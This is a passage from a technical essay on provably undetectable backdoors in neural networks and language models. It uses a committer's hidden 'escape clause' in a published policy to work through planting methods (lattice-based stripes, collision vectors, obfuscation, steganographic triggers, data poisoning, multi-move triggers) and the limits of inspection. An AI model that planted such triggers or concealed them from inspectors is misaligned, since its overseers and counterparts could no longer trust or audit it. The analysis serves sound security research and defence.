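Here $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the inner product (multiply matching entries and add the results), and $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. Enough random waves can approximate complicated functions, and the method takes little compute because the trainer fits only the last layer.

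The committer wants a vector $\mathsf{bk}$ that turns every wave upside down when added to the input. A cosine changes sign when its argument moves by half a turn, with or without extra whole turns. So each inner product $\langle g_i,\mathsf{bk}\rangle$ has to equal $j_i+\tfrac12$ for some whole number $j_i$. Then

$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+\mathsf{bk}\rangle+b_i)\bigr)=\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)+2\pi j_i+\pi\bigr)=-\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr).$$

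Every term of the sum changes sign, so the sum does too, and $h(x+\mathsf{bk})=-h(x)$. This holds for any weights $w_i$ that training produces, so the committer can train the last layer honestly, even with a method designed to resist adversarial examples. In the actual construction the inner products are only very close to half-integers, so the proof also assumes that the sum is never extremely close to zero, because a small error could then flip its sign.

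Because there are only two possible answers, a committer who can reverse the answer can choose it. In the running example, the committer leaves the input unchanged when it wants the policy to honour the deal and adds $\mathsf{bk}$ when it wants the policy to break the deal.

### Stripes in Gaussian noise

Vectors drawn fairly from a Gaussian would practically never fit a key in this way, so the committer has to pick the key first and then draw vectors that fit it but still pass for Gaussian. For this, Goldwasser and colleagues use the Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) problem, which Joan Bruna and colleagues introduced in 2021.

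In CLWE, a solver receives many pairs $(y,z)$, where $y$ is a Gaussian vector with $k$ entries and $z$ is a number between 0 and 1. Either each $z$ is an independent uniform draw, or

$$z=\gamma\langle y,u\rangle+e \pmod 1,$$

where $u$ is a secret direction (a vector of length 1), $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt k$, $e$ is a small Gaussian error, and "mod 1" means dropping whole numbers so that only the fractional part remains. The solver has to tell which of the two cases it is in.

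Suppose the committer keeps only the vectors $y$ whose $z$ is close to ½. These vectors lie in thin parallel layers spaced $1/\gamma$ apart along $u$. In all directions perpendicular to $u$, they are ordinary Gaussian noise. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If the committer sets $\mathsf{bk}=\gamma u$, the inner product of each vector with the key is close to a half-integer, as the backdoor requires.

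The layers are hard to notice without knowing $u$. With $k=100$ and $\gamma=20$, they are 0.05 apart, while the cloud of vectors has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The average and variance along $u$ are almost exactly those of a Gaussian, so tests based on averages, variances or correlations do not detect the layers. An inspector who projects the vectors onto $u$ will see stripes immediately. But projecting onto a direction five degrees away adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.087, which is wider than the gap between the layers and reduces the contrast between the stripes to order $10^{-26}$. The chance that a random direction in 100 dimensions falls within five degrees of $u$ is below one in $10^{100}$.

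The inspector could use a better method than guessing. However, Goldwasser and colleagues cite lower bounds for closely related problems, which rule out efficient detection by algorithms that rely only on statistical averages over the samples. They regard this as evidence that spectral methods, which look for directions of unusual variance, also fail. The backdoor is still statistically detectable, because an inspector with unlimited computing time could try all directions, and a moderate number of vectors would be enough to identify the right one.

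The committer also wants the trigger to change only a small part of the input. It picks $k$ of the $d$ coordinates at random, uses the striped vectors there, and fills the remaining coordinates with ordinary Gaussian numbers. The key is then zero outside the $k$ chosen coordinates. The theorem allows $k=d^{\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, but a smaller $k$ makes the key easier to find. For an input with a million coordinates and $\varepsilon=1/3$, the trigger changes only 100 of them, and finding the key is only as hard as solving a 100-dimensional problem.

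In their implementation, Collins and colleagues first sampled such vectors by drawing Gaussian vectors and keeping only those with $z$ near ½. This discards most draws, so they also derived a formula that produces the layers directly. The finished network computes the same cosines and weighted sum for every input. Unlike the signature check, it has no separate step that tests for a trigger, so an inspector has no such component to find.

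### The lattice assumption

The proof of undetectability shows that an efficient inspector who could tell backdoored networks from honest ones could also be used to tell Gaussian vectors from striped ones, which is as hard as CLWE. To classify a set of vectors, a solver uses them as the first layer of a network, trains the last layer in the usual way and gives the network to the inspector. The result is exactly an honest network if the vectors are Gaussian and exactly a backdoored one if they are striped, so the inspector's verdict on the network also identifies the vectors.

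CLWE is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices in many dimensions. One is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest non-zero vector, and another is to find a full set of independent vectors that are all nearly as short as possible. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of these problems is hard for quantum computers in the worst case, even if the answer only has to be right up to a polynomial factor. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the same kind of assumption. An efficient way of detecting the backdoor would give a quantum algorithm that solves both problems for every lattice. Collins and colleagues note that later work gave CLWE a firmer basis by also deriving its hardness from assumptions about classical computers.

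### A variant for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a construction for networks that use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The honest trainer again draws Gaussian vectors $g_i$. The network averages $\max(0,\langle g_i,x\rangle)$ over these vectors and outputs +1 if the average exceeds a threshold that the trainer sets from the data.

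The dishonest trainer draws the vectors with slightly higher variance, $1+\theta$ instead of 1, along a secret direction $s$ that involves only a few coordinates. Detecting such a direction is called sparse PCA (principal component analysis, the standard method of finding directions of high variance). This is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell a random network from one in which someone has linked every pair of points in a small hidden group.

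To use the backdoor, the committer adds $\lambda s$ to the input, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the change. The inner products then spread more widely around zero. Since the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, the average rises and crosses the threshold. This can push the answer only towards +1, so the committer would need a policy in which +1 is the answer it wants.

The key contributes less than the description suggests. An input of length 1 gives an average of about 0.40. With $\theta=0.5$, $\lambda=3$ and a key perpendicular to the input, the trigger raises the average to about 1.52. The same change to the input also raises the average to 1.26 in an honest network, because longer inputs produce larger averages in any network of this kind. Anyone can therefore push the answer towards +1 by lengthening the input. Goldwasser and colleagues present the construction to illustrate that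 their approach is general, and say they did not try to optimise it.

### Tampered randomness before neural networks

In both constructions, publishing the tampered random numbers doesn't help the counterpart, because it already has them as the first layer's weights and offsets.

Cryptographers had seen this kind of tampering before, in Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST published in 2006. Its specification included two fixed points on an elliptic curve, $P$ and $Q$. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that anyone who knew the number $a$ for which $P=aQ$ could predict the generator's future output after seeing a little of it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the designers knew $a$, and NIST later withdrew the generator.

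Such a number $a$ exists for every pair of points on that curve. Computing it from the points is infeasible, but someone who chose $a$ first and calculated $P$ from it would know it. The published specification would look the same whether or not the designers knew $a$, so the backdoor consisted entirely of that knowledge.

### Making different inputs look alike

The statistically undetectable backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues published in July 2026 works in deep networks, as long as they meet three constraints.

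- The first layer is the frozen Gaussian one described earlier, which compresses $d$ input numbers into $m$, with $m$ much smaller than $d$.
- The remaining layers can be trained freely, but they must roughly preserve distances. A small change in what enters them can't cause a very large change in the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness levels of an image's pixels.

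Random compression of this kind is a standard way to shrink data while approximately keeping its geometry. The constraint on the later layers is harder to meet because none of them can compress, and a classifier or policy that ends by choosing among a few options usually has a later layer that does.

To plant the backdoor, the committer picks a random vector $z$ whose $d$ entries are all +1 or −1. It then draws each row of the first layer from the Gaussian distribution, but subject to the condition that the row's inner product with $z$ is extremely small. With $d=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, an ordinary row's product with $z$ would typically be around 100 in size. The planted rows bring it down to roughly $10^{-28}$. If $A$ is the matrix of the first layer, then

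$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax.$$

The later layers receive almost identical numbers for $x$ and $x+z$, so the network's output barely changes even though all 10,000 input numbers have changed. The vector $z$ is the backdoor key, and it works for every input. As with the CLWE backdoor, observing a single use reveals the key.

This gives a committer less control than a trigger that dictates the output. The committer can only make the policy act as it already would in some other situation, and $z$ fixes how the two situations differ. That can still be enough to break a deal. Suppose the policy honours a deal if payment has arrived and declines otherwise, and one of its inputs is 1 if payment has arrived and 0 if it hasn't. The committer takes the description of an unpaid deal, which the policy correctly declines, and adds $z$ or $-z$, whichever raises the payment entry from 0 to 1. The result describes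 a paid deal, but the policy still declines it.

All the other entries have also moved up or down by 1. This doesn't matter if they are the last digits of large quantities, but it matters a great deal if many of them are yes/no entries, because each of those has to flip in the direction set by $z$ or $-z$. Only one combination of yes/no entries and its exact opposite would remain valid, and possibly neither describes anything that could happen. If the counterpart checks descriptions against reality, the committer would often be unable to use the clause.

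The clause also still works if the policy ends by choosing among a few actions, because nearly identical numbers will normally lead to the same choice. But the theorem doesn't cover such a policy, and the proof that outsiders can't find inputs the policy treats alike no longer holds, since a policy with only two actions treats many inputs alike.

### How much the key is worth

A secret is worth having only if others can't do the same without it. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this by the strength of the backdoor:

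$$\text{strength}=\frac{\text{smallest output difference an outsider can efficiently achieve}}{\text{largest output difference the key holder ever gets}}.$$

Both parties look for two distinct inputs whose outputs are as close as possible. A strength above 1 means the key lets its holder find a pair with closer outputs than anyone without the key can find.

The strength grows as $2^{d/m}$, while the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is of order $\sqrt{m/d}$. With $d/m=100$, the strength is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, and the distance is 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. At that distance, an inspector with unlimited time who is equally likely to be given either kind of network would identify it correctly at most 55% of the time. Doubling $d/m$ to 200 squares the strength, to about $10^{60}$, but lowers the distance only to 0.07.

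The full bound divides the strength by further factors. For 10,000 inputs compressed to 100 numbers, one of these factors is about 1,000, which leaves $10^{27}$. Another depends on how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. Bogdanov and colleagues use the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. At the common slope of 0.01, each layer can reduce the guaranteed strength by a factor of 100. With ten layers, about $10^7$ would remain, and with fourteen, the guaranteed strength would fall below 1. The actual strength could be much higher than the theorem guarantees.

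The bound on outsiders again assumes that worst-case lattice problems are hard. At these sizes, ignoring constants, the best efficient method known for finding a vector like $z$ in a given matrix would bring the inner products down to about 10, while the committer's are about $10^{-28}$.

By the same standard, the CLWE backdoor has a strength below 1, since outsiders can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn and don't describe the attack, but the formula for the features suggests how one might work. In an honest network, the correlation between a feature before and after a change of length $r$ is $e^{-2\pi^2r^2}$. If someone changes a single coordinate by 1, the correlation is below $10^{-8}$, so the new features are almost uncorrelated with the old ones and the network may give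 either answer. An outsider can try several such changes and keep one that reverses the answer. The key, which has 100 non-zero entries, moves the input a distance of 20 to reverse it.

This calculation isn't a proof, since training may have made the answer stable over a wider region. If the calculation is right, policies of this kind make poor commitments even without a backdoor, because anyone who can adjust a policy's inputs can change what it does. The CLWE construction still proves that a trainer can hide a structure in the weights that no efficient inspector will find, but not that the structure gives the trainer an advantage.

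### What the committer knows

The statistical backdoor is nearly invisible because honest first layers also have colliding inputs. For $d=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, as before, a vector of +1s and −1s is a collision vector if its inner product with every row is smaller in magnitude than $2\cdot2^{-100}$ times the usual size of 100. A random vector meets this condition for one honest Gaussian row with probability about $1.6\cdot2^{-100}$, and for all 100 rows with probability about $1.6^{100}\cdot2^{-10{,}000}$. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ vectors of +1s and −1s, so an honest first layer has on average about $1.6^{100}$ collision vectors, or about $10^{20}$.

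Planting a backdoor makes layers with more collision vectors somewhat more likely than they should be, but it does not create a new kind of weakness in the network. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of collision vectors rarely strays far from its average, so planting shifts the distribution of the weights very little. The remaining shift makes the weights slightly smaller than they should be, which an inspector can test for.

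An honest committer and a dishonest one could therefore publish the same file. The dishonest one knows one of the $10^{20}$ collision vectors because it drew $z$ and the weights together. The honest one drew only the weights, and if the lattice assumption holds, neither it nor the counterpart can find a collision vector afterwards. The backdoor depends almost entirely on what the committer knows, just as the weakness of Dual EC DRBG depended on knowing $a$.

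A counterpart should therefore ask for evidence of where the random numbers came from, for instance whether both parties generated them together. More inspectors, better tools and longer examinations can't settle whether the committer has a clause, because the file contains almost no evidence about it. For the same reason, an honest committer can't show its innocence by opening the network further, though a dishonest one could reveal $z$ at any time to prove that it had trained the model.

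The experiments by Bogdanov and colleagues mostly lie outside the range where this reasoning applies. They trained a network on small pictures of clothing, with 784 pixels compressed to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using its output was right about 89% of the time, against at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network can still learn under the constraints. But the ratio $d/m$ is only about 3. The formulas give a strength of around 8, before the further divisions, and a total variation distance of about 0.57, which guarantees very little. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate of that distance to future work.

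In another test, Bogdanov and colleagues planted vectors in single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, then ran three search algorithms to look for comparable vectors. The layer shrank the planted vector to a length of about $10^{-10}$, while the shortest length any search achieved was 0.03. They put the strength at roughly $10^9$, far more than the theorem promises at this size. By the count above, however, an honest layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs would contain such an extreme vector with a probability below one in $10^{60}$. In this case the clause is in the weights, and an exhaustive search would expose it. If the committer makes the inner products smaller still, a standard lattice algorithm called LLL can recover the vector, at least in small layers. Bogdanov and colleagues think it is plausible that no efficient test can detect planting between these extremes, but they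 haven't proved it.

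## How far the proofs reach: deep networks, language models and sequential policies

The white-box backdoors hidden in random starting weights need a first layer that stays random throughout training. A committer's policy is more likely to be a language model or a deep network whose layers were all trained. Some results for such networks prove undetectability, but only relative to an unusual kind of honest network. Others show only that particular detectors missed the backdoor.

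### Networks rewritten by obfuscation

The most general white-box theorem comes from Kalavasis and colleagues. It covers networks of any depth and any training method, as long as honest trainers also obfuscate their networks before releasing them. The obfuscation has to meet a standard called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An obfuscator takes a Boolean circuit, which is a program built from logic gates, and returns another circuit that gives the same output on every input. It meets the standard if, for any two circuits $C_0$ and $C_1$ that have the same size and compute the same function, every efficient test $A$ has only a negligible advantage in telling their obfuscated versions apart:

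$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\mathrm{iO}(C_0))=1]-\Pr[A(\mathrm{iO}(C_1))=1]\bigr|\le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

Kalavasis and colleagues obfuscate a network by converting it into a circuit, obfuscating the circuit and converting the result back into a network. Rounding in the conversions makes the new network only approximately equivalent to the original.

The definition alone doesn't hide a backdoor, because a backdoored network and an honest one give different answers on triggers and so don't compute the same function. The usual fix uses a pseudorandom generator, a public function that stretches a random string of $n$ bits into $2n$ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random ones. Kalavasis and colleagues include this among their tools.

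Suppose a network contains a check that is triggered only if the generator maps part of the input to a fixed string $r$. If $r$ is truly random, almost certainly no input can trigger the check, because the generator can produce at most $2^n$ of the $2^{2n}$ possible strings. The network then computes the same function as one without the check, so iO makes the two indistinguishable. If the committer instead computes $r$ by running the generator on a secret string, anyone who knows that string can trigger the check. An inspector who could tell this network from the one with a random $r$ could also tell the generator's output from random bits. So no efficient inspector can distinguish the backdoored network from one without a check. Kalavasis and colleagues add digital signatures to make the backdoor non-replicable.

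The theorem assumes that one-way functions and iO exist. Cryptographers have known how to construct iO from well-studied assumptions since 2021, but Bogdanov and colleagues call backdoors built on it inefficient and far from practical. They also object that the honest models are contrived, because even these must contain neural-network versions of obfuscated circuits. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as purely theoretical, and leave open whether weaker cryptography or practical obfuscation methods would be enough.

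The objection is stronger for a disclosed policy than for a commercial classifier, because a committer publishes its policy so that others can examine it. Few honest committers would have a reason to obfuscate, so a counterpart loses little by refusing obfuscated policies.

### Language models

A trigger for an image or a loan application can sit in the least significant bits of a number in the input. Text has no such bits, so Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking content. Their result for language models makes the additional assumption that the committer has a suitable steganographic function.

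In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Andis Draguns and co-authors compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. According to Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no polynomial-time adversary can produce a trigger, even with all the weights, but the backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable. An inspector might therefore detect the backdoor without being able to trigger it.

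This guarantee defeats a common test of language models, in which testers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour. If the policy contains a clause of this kind, the search will fail however skilled the testers are, so a failed search gives almost no evidence about whether the clause exists. A counterpart who finds suspicious structure in the weights can still refuse the policy.

### Image classifiers after training

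In May 2026 two papers tried to extend white-box undetectability to ordinary image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, offers a proof, while Eggen and colleagues offer a conjecture and experiments.

A proof of undetectability has to compare backdoored models with a distribution of honest ones, and nobody knows the distribution of weights that training produces. Choudhary and colleagues construct an honest distribution by adding a little Gaussian noise to a trained classifier. If the classifier's top class usually leads by a large enough margin, the noise changes almost none of its answers. They argue that any sound detector must therefore treat the noisy classifier as clean. The backdoored classifier has the same kind of noise plus a weak pattern along secret sparse directions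 in its last layers. Telling the two apart is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem whose hardness the 2022 backdoor for ReLU networks also relies on.

The guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic one. An inspector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but it need not be negligible, because the planted clique conjecture behind sparse PCA doesn't imply that much. Eggen and colleagues also object that training would not naturally produce a classifier with deliberately added noise. If the committer started from a public model, a counterpart can therefore subtract the public weights from the published ones and find the noise. It can't tell whether the noise conceals a pattern, but it can refuse a policy with unexplained noise.

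The experiments show another gap between the theorem and networks of realistic size. On the CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, was 86.8% accurate, and adding noise alone didn't change this. With the backdoor, its accuracy averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and here it would often distinguish the backdoored network from the noisy reference. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it is asymptotic. The vision transformer lost only 0.2 points on the same images. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across all the networks tested, much worse than measuring accuracy might have done on ResNet-18.

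Triggers in the vision transformer worked 99.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. Triggers in ResNet-18 worked 60.8% of the time on a set of traffic signs, with large differences between attempts. A committer could test several versions privately and publish the most reliable one, so it could achieve a higher success rate than these averages.

Eggen and colleagues strengthen a direction that the classifier already uses to separate two classes. An inspector can estimate that direction, so the 2022 proof, which relies on a random secret direction, doesn't apply. They only conjecture that no practical test would detect the change, and they assume that the inspector can't train clean models for comparison. That assumption may be reasonable for a customer who has outsourced training, but a counterpart with the training data and enough computing power could train its own clean models.

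Their comparison with clean networks also shows that the planted change sometimes adds little to the trigger's success rate. When the task was to make a vision transformer mistake cars for trucks, the trigger succeeded 91% of the time on the clean network and 95% on the backdoored one, so an outsider able to compute the trigger would hardly need the backdoor. The backdoor made a much larger difference in one medical task, where the trigger succeeded 19% of the time on a clean ResNet-18 and 96% on the backdoored one.

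The table sets these results beside the earlier ones.

| Result | Networks covered | Assumption | Status of undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | One-way functions | Black-box, proved |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | One random layer of waves | Hard lattice problems | White-box, proved |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One random layer of ReLUs | Planted clique | White-box, proved, but with an advantage that may not be negligible |
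| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep, with a frozen random first layer and later layers that preserve distances | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the key's value | Statistical, proved |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, after obfuscation | iO and one-way functions | White-box, proved |
| Draguns and co-authors | Transformer language models | Security of the built-in cryptography | Not fully white-box undetectable; triggers can't be elicited |
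| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers that end in ReLU layers | Sparse PCA | White-box, proved against a noisy reference, but with an advantage that may not be negligible |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and vision transformers | No proof | Conjectured and tested |

### Backdoors taught through training data

Every construction in the table inserts its backdoor through the network's weights, random numbers or structure. Most backdoors that researchers study in language models come from poisoned data instead. The trainer adds examples that pair triggers with the unwanted answer, and the model learns the backdoor through ordinary training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning can't give a backdoor cryptographic protection if the labels are the only means of inserting it.

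Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The trainer draws inputs from some distribution, labels each one using $V$, and trains on the resulting sample $S$. Nothing else in the procedure may depend on $V$, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers. Suppose the finished model fails to fire on a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires wrongly on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. Kaneko's lemma states that the training procedure is then itself a way of learning $V$. Someone with a labelled sample can run the procedure and use the resulting model to classify new inputs:

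$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x),$$

where $B$ is 1 if the model fires on $x$ and 0 otherwise. On inputs from the same distribution, $h_S$ disagrees with $V$ at most $\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$ of the time. The proof is short because a model that fires on the right inputs has, by definition, learned which inputs are triggers.

An efficient poisoning procedure can therefore install a rule only if some efficient algorithm can learn it. In that case, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule by repeating the attacker's training. A secret key doesn't help the attacker. A defender who sees the input can read any key it contains, and a key in the weights can have arrived there only through the labels, so the lemma applies.

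Kaneko tested the dichotomy on the language models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tuned each model to produce a fixed phrase in response to a trigger. The defender fine-tuned the same base model, with an equal number of labelled examples, to detect whether an input was a trigger.

In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight and the results were added. The list was a trigger if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the accuracies on new inputs were as follows, where guessing would score 0.5:

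| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Hard | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

For the hard rule, the attacker's models still had an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples, because they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short to make the hard rule cryptographically secure, so although ordinary fine-tuning couldn't learn it in this experiment, another efficient method might.

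In the second experiment, a text was a trigger if it contained every one of $k$ chosen strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. Kaneko compared how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 5% error, testing sample sizes that were each about three times the last. At every $k$, the attacker's typical requirement was either equal to the defender's or one step lower. A defender without true labels could use an existing tool to guess the trigger strings, then label texts by checking whether they activated the backdoor. This worked as well as true labels for one or two strings and usually took about one step more data for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

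The third experiment used three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' accuracies were 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defenders' were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88.

This helps a counterpart only under two conditions. First, the attacker must be able to manipulate only the labels. A committer that trains its own policy also controls the weights and the random numbers, and could even choose training inputs that depend on a secret key, which the lemma excludes. Second, the defender needs a representative set of labelled triggers. The counterpart may have none before the committer uses its clause, and will never have enough if the committer uses it only once. A counterpart that obtains the full training data has the committer's own examples, but it still has to identify which ones matter.

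The lemma is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor, so a poisoned clause can still escape notice. But if the committer uses the clause often enough for others to collect a representative sample, they can learn to recognise its triggers, and cryptography cannot prevent this.

### Triggers that take several moves

The theorems in the table treat a network as a function that takes one input and returns one answer. A policy that acts over time receives a stream of inputs, and its actions affect later ones. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instant triggers, such as a small patch in the corner of a single image, from sequential triggers, such as a particular series of four actions.

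A policy needs memory to recognise a series of moves, unless its current input includes a record of the earlier ones. *BACKDOORL* (2021) studies agents that compete in simulated games, where the trigger consists of the opponent's actions. After the opponent returns to normal play, the backdoored agent has to remember that it saw the trigger.

Opponents' actions are a convenient trigger because the committer doesn't have to tamper with the policy's sensors. It can make legal moves itself or get an accomplice to make them. If the policy trades in a market, for example, a company that the committer secretly controls could place small orders whose sizes encode a message. Filtering the policy's inputs one at a time would miss the message if every order looked ordinary.

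The committer can also spread the signature over many steps. A policy that takes a dozen rounded numbers as input can't receive a 512-bit signature in one step. But if an accomplice chooses among four ordinary moves at each step, each move carries two bits, and the signature takes 256 moves. The policy must observe the moves accurately and store them, so a noisy environment or a short memory would make this harder.

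The forgery argument for signature triggers appears to extend to sequential policies if one treats the whole history of moves as the input. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem does not cover this extension, which gives only black-box undetectability.

Even without cryptography, the number of possible series of actions grows quickly with their length. With ten possible actions, there are 10,000 series of four and $10^{20}$ of twenty. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, point out that an inspector may not know the length of the trigger, and that actions may vary continuously. They therefore train a second agent to find actions that make the target fail. The second agent acts for a while, then stays still for 50 steps while the inspector watches the target's reward. In their tests, this separated every backdoored agent from the clean ones.

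The method relies on the backdoor lowering the agent's reward, as it does in those attacks by making the agent lose. An escape clause needn't have this effect. In the running example, it raises the committer's payoff from 5 to 12, so an inspector would have to search for moves that hurt the counterpart instead. Searching by trial and reward also works best when a partly correct trigger has some effect. A signature with one wrong bit has none, so the second agent couldn't tell that it was close.

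Yu and colleagues claim more broadly that backdoored policies inevitably shift their action probabilities even when no trigger is present. They measured such shifts in three variants of one known attack and two of another. The evidence supports the claim for backdoors learned alongside the normal task during training. The claim can't hold for every backdoor, because a policy with a separate signature check has exactly the same action probabilities as the original policy on every input without a valid signature.

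### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy through trial and reward rather than labelled answers. No published theorem appears to establish white-box undetectability specifically for policies trained this way. Some general theorems still cover them, because their proofs don't depend on how training works. The signature construction can be attached to any finished policy and gives black-box undetectability. The obfuscation theorem allows any training method before the obfuscation step. The statistical bound of Bogdanov and colleagues holds for every efficient training algorithm that leaves the random first layer unchanged, although the rest of their theorem doesn't cover a policy that ends by choosing among a few actions. None of these theorems establishes white-box undetectability for an unobfuscated policy in which reinforcement learning has adjusted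 every layer, which is the case a counterpart would most often meet.

Work on reinforcement learning uses weaker notions of stealth. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) requires the backdoored policy to earn nearly the best possible reward in the original task. In the running example, if a policy broke one deal in 1,000, the counterpart would lose only 0.015 per deal on average, so the policy could pass such a test even if its weights revealed the backdoor. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) contains a theorem about how hard it is to detect a change in performance on clean inputs, but it also doesn't settle what an inspector could learn from the weights.

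Kaneko's lemma extends to language models trained on human preferences, where poisoned comparisons shape a reward model, which then shapes the policy. If the trigger rule enters only through those comparisons, the whole pipeline counts as a learner for that rule. A defender with an equivalent labelled sample can then reconstruct the rule, even though reinforcement learning produced the final weights.

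## What a possible escape clause does to the value of disclosure

A counterpart will seldom know whether a committer has used one of these constructions. It still has to decide whether to enter the deal. The case for staying out has four premises:

1. Planting a clause costs the committer almost nothing.
2. No feasible inspection changes the counterpart's estimate of whether a clause is there.
3. The committer can deliver the trigger when it matters.
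4. Using the clause pays, even after all the consequences.

If all four are true, a self-interested committer will plant a clause and use it, and the counterpart won't detect it beforehand. Publishing the weights then protects the counterpart against the clause no better than a bare promise would.

If inspection is uninformative but the other premises are false, the counterpart keeps whatever suspicion it started with, which may be very low. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. Their theorems show that the risk exists but not how large it is, so the counterpart has to estimate its size from the committer's costs and incentives.

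### What planting costs

The 2022 constructions take little extra computation, since they require little more than adding a signature check to a finished network or choosing different random numbers for otherwise honest training.

The larger drawback for a committer is the restricted choice of network. If it wants proof that its backdoor is undetectable even to someone with white-box access, it has to publish one of the unusual networks that the proofs cover. Such a network may perform worse than an ordinary one, or the counterpart may refuse it. A committer that publishes an ordinary deep network can still plant a backdoor with little effort, but it has to hope that nobody finds it.

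The backdoor key is also a liability, because anyone who steals it can control the policy. This gives a committer that is certain it will never cheat a reason not to plant an escape clause. A less certain committer may plant one, even while sincerely expecting to honour the deal, if it thinks the clause has little downside now and might be worth 7 later.

A provider may also face consequences if someone detects its tampering, as Bogdanov and colleagues point out. Suppose the penalty is 100. If inspectors find and prove one clause in ten, the expected penalty for planting a clause is 10, more than the 7 it could bring in. If they find one in ten thousand, the expected penalty is 0.01. The expected penalty is therefore low largely because inspection is weak, and better inspection would undermine the first two premises.

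### What an inspection is worth

Suppose the counterpart thinks there is a 30% chance that a policy contains a clause. Its inspector runs a test that 99% of clean policies and 98% of backdoored ones pass. If the policy passes, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr[\text{clause}\mid\text{pass}]=\frac{0.30\times0.98}{0.30\times0.98+0.70\times0.99}\approx 0.298.$$

The counterpart's suspicion has fallen from 30% to 29.8%.

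An alarm would raise it to 46%, which is a substantial change, but the test raises an alarm only 1.3% of the time. For a test with two outcomes and an initial suspicion $s$, the average size of the change is

$$2s(1-s)\,\mathrm{Adv}_A,$$

where $\mathrm{Adv}_A$ is the inspector's distinguishing advantage, here 0.01. The result is 0.42 percentage points. If the advantage is negligible, so is the average change.

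The test is worth just as little in the running example. Suppose the committer is certain to use an escape clause if it has one. A counterpart that enters without testing expects a payoff of $0.7\times5-0.3\times10=0.5$. One that tests first and stays out after an alarm expects 0.525. The test therefore adds 0.025, while a perfect test would add 3.

Running more tests doesn't get around undetectability, because 100 feasible tests in a row make up one larger feasible test, and undetectability limits the advantage of the whole battery. If the counterpart could run 100 independent tests, each as good as this one, a policy that passed them all would have only a 13% chance of containing a clause. But against a white-box undetectable clause in a large enough network, no feasible test keeps even a one-point gap, so the counterpart can't build up evidence by repeating such tests.

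Hiring an auditor doesn't escape this limit, since the auditor's computing power is limited in the same way. *ServeGuard* (2026), which concerns model components supplied by third parties, adds that a confidential audit still requires the recipient to trust someone, now the auditor. It proposes certifying one exact property instead of searching for backdoors. The certificate proves that an adapter, a set of weights added to a base model, reads nothing from a specified part of that model's internal state. It doesn't remove any exposure already in the base model.

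Inspection can still be informative if some dishonest committers are careless. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the policy contains a crude backdoor, which an inspector always finds, and a 10% chance that it contains an undetectable one. If every clean policy passes, a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 30% to $0.10/(0.10+0.70)$, or 12.5%. This makes inspection worth doing, but a capable committer that expects it will avoid the crude methods.

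### When the counterpart should enter

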